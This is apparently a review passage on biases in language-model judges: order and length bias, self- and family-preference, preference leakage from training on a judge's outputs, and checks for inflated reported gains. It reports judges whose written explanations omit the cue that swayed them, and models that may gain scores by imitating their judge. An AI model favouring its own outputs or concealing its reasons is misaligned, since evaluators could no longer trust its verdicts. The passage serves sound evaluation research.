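Zheng and colleagues tested position bias by having models judge pairs of similar answers, written by GPT-3.5 to the same question, in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65 percent of cases, and in 30 percent it favoured whichever answer came first. For Claude-v1, these figures were 24 and 75 percent. To test verbosity bias, they lengthened 23 answers by adding a reworded copy of a list already in the answer. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the longer version 91 percent of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it only 9 percent of the time.

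*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) audited eight newer judges: four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four releases of the MiniMax M2 series. The audit used LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs designed to mislead judges. Swapping the order of the answers changed 32 percent of Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts and 12 to 15 percent of those from the MiniMax models, the strongest of the eight. The score for verbosity bias, measured by adding a fixed, harmless piece of padding, fell from 0.547 to about 0.13.

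Better judges were less biased, but larger models were not always better judges. Qwen3's accuracy on LLMBar rose from 46 percent at 1.7 billion parameters to 62 percent at 4 billion and 68 percent at 32 billion. On PandaLM, a broader set of pairs, however, the 1.7-billion-parameter model did as well as the largest. Only the gain from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters was statistically significant, and no MiniMax release was significantly better than the one before it.

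Norman and colleagues found almost no verbosity bias in any of their 21 judges. On ordinary MT-Bench answers, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict never exceeded 0.011. This doesn't contradict the audit, because padding an answer tests something different. The correlation is also hard to interpret, since even an unbiased judge would show some if the better answers tended to be longer.

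A third approach sorts pairs by which answer is more elaborate. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested four fast "System-1" decision models on the 11,943 pairs of RM-Bench. When the worse answer was more elaborate, the models chose correctly in 73 to 82 percent of cases, 9 to 17 percentage points less often than when the better answer was more elaborate. As of late 2026, judges could still mistake elaboration for quality.

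A judge model can be consistent and still biased, since one that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always repeated their verdicts when they saw the same pair again, yet both strongly favoured the answer in one position.

A judge's written explanation doesn't reliably reveal its biases. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) labelled one answer as dating from 1950 and the other from 2025, then swapped the labels. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it had the newer date, but its explanations never mentioned the dates.

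### Why more judges may not help

Combining the verdicts of several judges can improve accuracy if the judges make mistakes on different pairs. If three judges are each right 75 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, their majority verdict is right 84 percent of the time. With five such judges, the figure rises to 90 percent. If the judges all make mistakes on the same pairs, the majority verdict is no more accurate than a single judge's.

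Yang and colleagues measured how strongly a judge's errors correlate when it votes several times at a temperature of 0.7. On LLMBar, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges. Their formula, which assumes that a judge's chance of being right varies from pair to pair, predicts that at a correlation of 0.7, three votes will raise average accuracy only from 75 to 75.5 percent.

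The comparison across all the single-model juries suggests that votes from the same model tend to share errors. Predictions that assumed independent errors missed the measured accuracy on LLMBar by a median of 7.8 points, and allowing for the correlation reduced this to 0.8. The paper's own example is less convincing. One, three and five votes from Qwen3-1.7B gave accuracies of 46.3, 47.5 and 48.2 percent, but a judge that is wrong more often than right wouldn't gain from independent votes either, since the majority would usually be wrong too.

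Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if the judges' errors were independent. Some response pairs mislead almost every judge, and a shared prompt may encourage the same mistakes. A mixed jury can still be useful if its members overlook different things. In *Reasoning Jury*, combining judges helped mostly by catching errors that a single judge had missed.

### Self-preference

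A judge that picks its own answer may be biased, or the answer may be better. In a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10 percent higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25 percent higher, but the data were too limited to establish self-preference. One way to tell the difference is to measure quality with trusted outside verdicts, as Chen, Wang and colleagues do in *Beyond the Surface*.

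An April 2026 study compared answers of about equal quality instead. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, are a different group from the one that ran the July audit. They collected answers from 20 models to 100 AlpacaEval instructions, and measured self-preference as follows:

1. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are not among the 20 models, score every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers to the same question count as equal if their average scores differ by at most 0.25.
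2. Each of the 20 models compares its own answers with equally good ones from other models, in both orders. The study records how often it picks its own answer both times.
3. The same model compares equally good answers from two other models, one of which the researchers have designated as the target. The study records how often it picks the target both times.
4. The self-preference score is the first rate minus the second.

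LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, had the highest score. It chose its own answer in 74.1 percent of comparisons and the target in 43.4 percent, a difference of 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score, at −0.229. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of others, and three showed no significant preference. Because self-preference varies this much between models, researchers have to measure it for the judge they use.

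Among the smaller models, Gemma-3-12B scored 0.181, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct −0.060 and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct −0.001. The test can't measure self-preference in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct because the model's verdicts almost always changed with the order of the answers. It picked its own answer in both orders only 0.7 percent of the time, and the target just as rarely, so its near-zero score is not evidence of impartiality.

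The study's claim that subtracting the baseline also removes a judge's general preferences for style and length seems doubtful. A model that prefers long answers probably writes long answers too, so its own answers benefit in every comparison. In the baseline, the target is sometimes longer and sometimes shorter, so the preference largely averages out. The score may therefore measure a judge's preference for a style it shares rather than for its own work, though either gives it the same unfair advantage in a benchmark.

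### Preference for the judge's own family

Judging with a different model from the same family doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni and colleagues used models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families. A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders, on 194 prompts, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge assessed its own answers.

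The Qwen and Yi judges each favoured their own family's answers by 7.6 points. Awuni and colleagues measured this by comparing the support that the same answers received from different judges. Qwen's answers received 62.0 percent support from the Qwen judge and 54.4 percent from the other three judges, while Yi's answers received 49.7 percent from the Yi judge and 42.1 percent from the others. Comparing the support a judge gives its own family with the support it gives other families would be misleading, because the families' answers differed in quality. Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst, so even an unbiased Qwen judge would favour Qwen. That comparison gives a difference of 16.0 points for Qwen and −0.4 for Yi.

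The advantage for text from a judge's own model family was 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama, with an overall estimate of 6.7. It persisted after controls for length, style and people's verdicts. Familiarity may partly explain it, because text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable per token to that judge. Controlling for predictability reduced the estimated advantage by 61 percent, although the experiment can't show that predictability causes it.

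These judges were also very sensitive to order. Swapping the answers changed the winner in 55.4 percent of cases, and in 78.8 percent with the Gemma judge. A judge that guessed at random would change half of its verdicts, so a higher rate means that it systematically follows position. Awuni and colleagues counted conflicting verdicts as ties, which may have hidden some of the family preference. Replacing a judge panel that balanced the four families with other panels changed 18.5 percent of individual outcomes.

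### Preference leakage

A small model can benefit from a judge's preferences if it was trained on data the judge generated, even when the two models belong to different families. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers, then had the same three models judge the resulting student models against each other on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard.

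If $W_{ij}$ is the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$, the preference leakage score for two models is

$$\text{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-\bar W_i}{\bar W_i} + \frac{W_{jj}-\bar W_j}{\bar W_j}\right), \qquad \bar W_i = \frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2}$$

For example, suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a 62 percent win rate against Gemini's student, and Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 38 percent. The average is 50, and GPT-4o's figure is 12 points higher, which is 24 percent of 50. The calculation for Gemini's student gives the same result, so the score is 24 percent. Here, that means each judge rated its own student 12 percentage points above the two judges' average.

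With Mistral-7B as the student and GPT-4o and Gemini as the two models, the average scores over both benchmarks were these:

| Relation between the data source and the judge | Score, percent |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6 |
| The data source learned from the judge's answers | 19.3 to 22.3 |
| Same family, same series | 8.9 |
| Same family, different series | 2.8 |
| Same model, but it only ranked answers for DPO | 5.2 |

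The last row is the most relevant to preference training. When the judge supplied rankings instead of answers to imitate, the score was less than a quarter as high. In the other rows, the students learned by SFT, which teaches them the exact wording and format of the judge's answers. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove their style roughly halved the leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini students, from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. In tests with several model families, the smallest students showed the most leakage. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mainly pick up surface features that recur throughout the data.

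But the headline figure of about 24 percent applies to only one pair of judges. For GPT-4o and Llama, the score was −0.1 percent with Mistral-7B as the student and 1.7 percent with Qwen. All the high scores between different generators involved Gemini. The formula can't show which of two judges is biased, because both halves of it depend on the same disagreement between them. Gemini may have strongly favoured its own students, or GPT-4o and Llama may have similar preferences.

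In their study of Direct Nash Optimization, Tsai and colleagues used GPT-4o as labeller, teacher and judge. GPT-4o's answers were the chosen ones in 23 to 67 percent of each round's new pairs. The lower DPO figure from Li and colleagues accounts for the labelling but not for this exposure to GPT-4o's answers, and the SFT figure overstates the exposure, so neither can serve as a correction. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that part of their gain may come from answers that resemble GPT-4o's.

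Their runs with another labeller provide a partial check. When Llama 3.1 70B replaced GPT-4o as the labeller, the smaller Llama kept about three-fifths of its LC gain. The larger gain with GPT-4o's labels may reflect better labels or a model that learned to suit its judge, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. The remaining gain suggests that the improvement didn't depend entirely on GPT-4o's labels, although GPT-4o still judged the results.

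Other methods carry a similar risk. SynPO and SGPO both train on answers by GPT-4 Turbo, the default judge for AlpacaEval 2.0, and SPA and DICE start from pairs that GPT-4 labelled. The improvement can still be real when the training data and the judge share a source. The University of New Hampshire's *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* reports that using a judge model to improve search and answer systems produced gains that people confirmed. The measurement is distorted when the same judge also scores the result.

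### Noise and bias

An inaccurate judge doesn't necessarily create false improvements. Suppose a trained model really gives the better answer in 60 percent of comparisons, and the judge is right 75 percent of the time, whichever model deserves to win. The trained model then gets a measured win rate of

$$0.75 \times 0.60 + 0.25 \times 0.40 = 0.55$$

If a judge picks the better response 75 percent of the time and its errors are random, a model with a true win rate of 60 percent gets a measured rate of 55, so its lead over an even result shrinks from 10 points to 5. In general, a judge with accuracy $a$ multiplies the lead by $2a-1$, the same factor by which random labelling errors weaken the DPO gradient. A model with a true win rate of 50 percent still gets 50. These errors make gains harder to detect, but researchers can compensate by using more prompts, about four times as many when the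 lead is halved.

A biased judge, by contrast, might be right 75 percent of the time but make all its errors in favour of the trained model, perhaps because that model's answers are longer. If the two models are equally good, the trained model wins the half of the comparisons in which its answer is better and another quarter by mistake. Its measured win rate is 75 percent even though training has brought no improvement, and more prompts would only make this false result look more certain.

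A judge's bias does more harm when it favours something that training changes, such as length or resemblance to GPT-4o, than when it affects a model equally before and after training. In the second case, much of the bias cancels out when researchers compare the two scores. In an extreme case that Tsai and colleagues mention, a fixed reply unrelated to the questions reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0.

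### Checks on a reported gain

The simplest check for position bias is to judge each pair of responses in both orders and report how often the verdict changes. Random ordering, which AlpacaEval uses, stops the bias from favouring either model on average, but the bias still moves the measured win rate towards 50 percent. If a judge follows position on 30 percent of pairs, a true win rate of 60 percent is measured as 57 percent.

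A second judge should come from a family that had no part in writing or labelling the training data. It should assess the same saved answers as the first judge, from the models before and after training, so that only the judge changes. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) uses this design on 500 Arena-Hard prompts, replacing GPT-4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also tests GPT-4.1 with instructions changed to put factual accuracy first. Absolute scores may differ between judges, but a real improvement should appear with both.

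Human ratings are the most direct test of whether people prefer the new answers. They are most informative when people compare the two models being evaluated, because a judge's agreement with people across a wide range of models is little evidence that it can rank two similar ones. With 400 comparisons, a win rate near 50 percent has a standard error of 2.5 points, which is small enough to distinguish a 60 percent win rate from an even split, but not a 53 percent one. The raters shouldn't know which model wrote which answer.

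People can also check the judge by rating a sample of answers themselves. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) uses other judge models to choose the sample. It draws 20 random subsets and keeps the one in which the judge's agreement with those models is closest to its agreement with them on the full set. Across 15 datasets, this needed 32.5 percent fewer human ratings than a random sample.

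Training the model several times with different random seeds shows how much of a gain could be luck, while judging the same answers again measures only the randomness of the judge. Repeated training takes a lot of compute, but even two or three runs of the main method and its closest baseline would help readers interpret a difference of a few points.

Tasks with checkable answers, such as maths problems, programs with tests and instructions with a word limit, need no judge model. They can reveal declines in ability that a chat benchmark misses, such as the drop in GSM8K accuracy in the Self-Rewarding experiment, but they can't measure whether a conversation is pleasant or useful.
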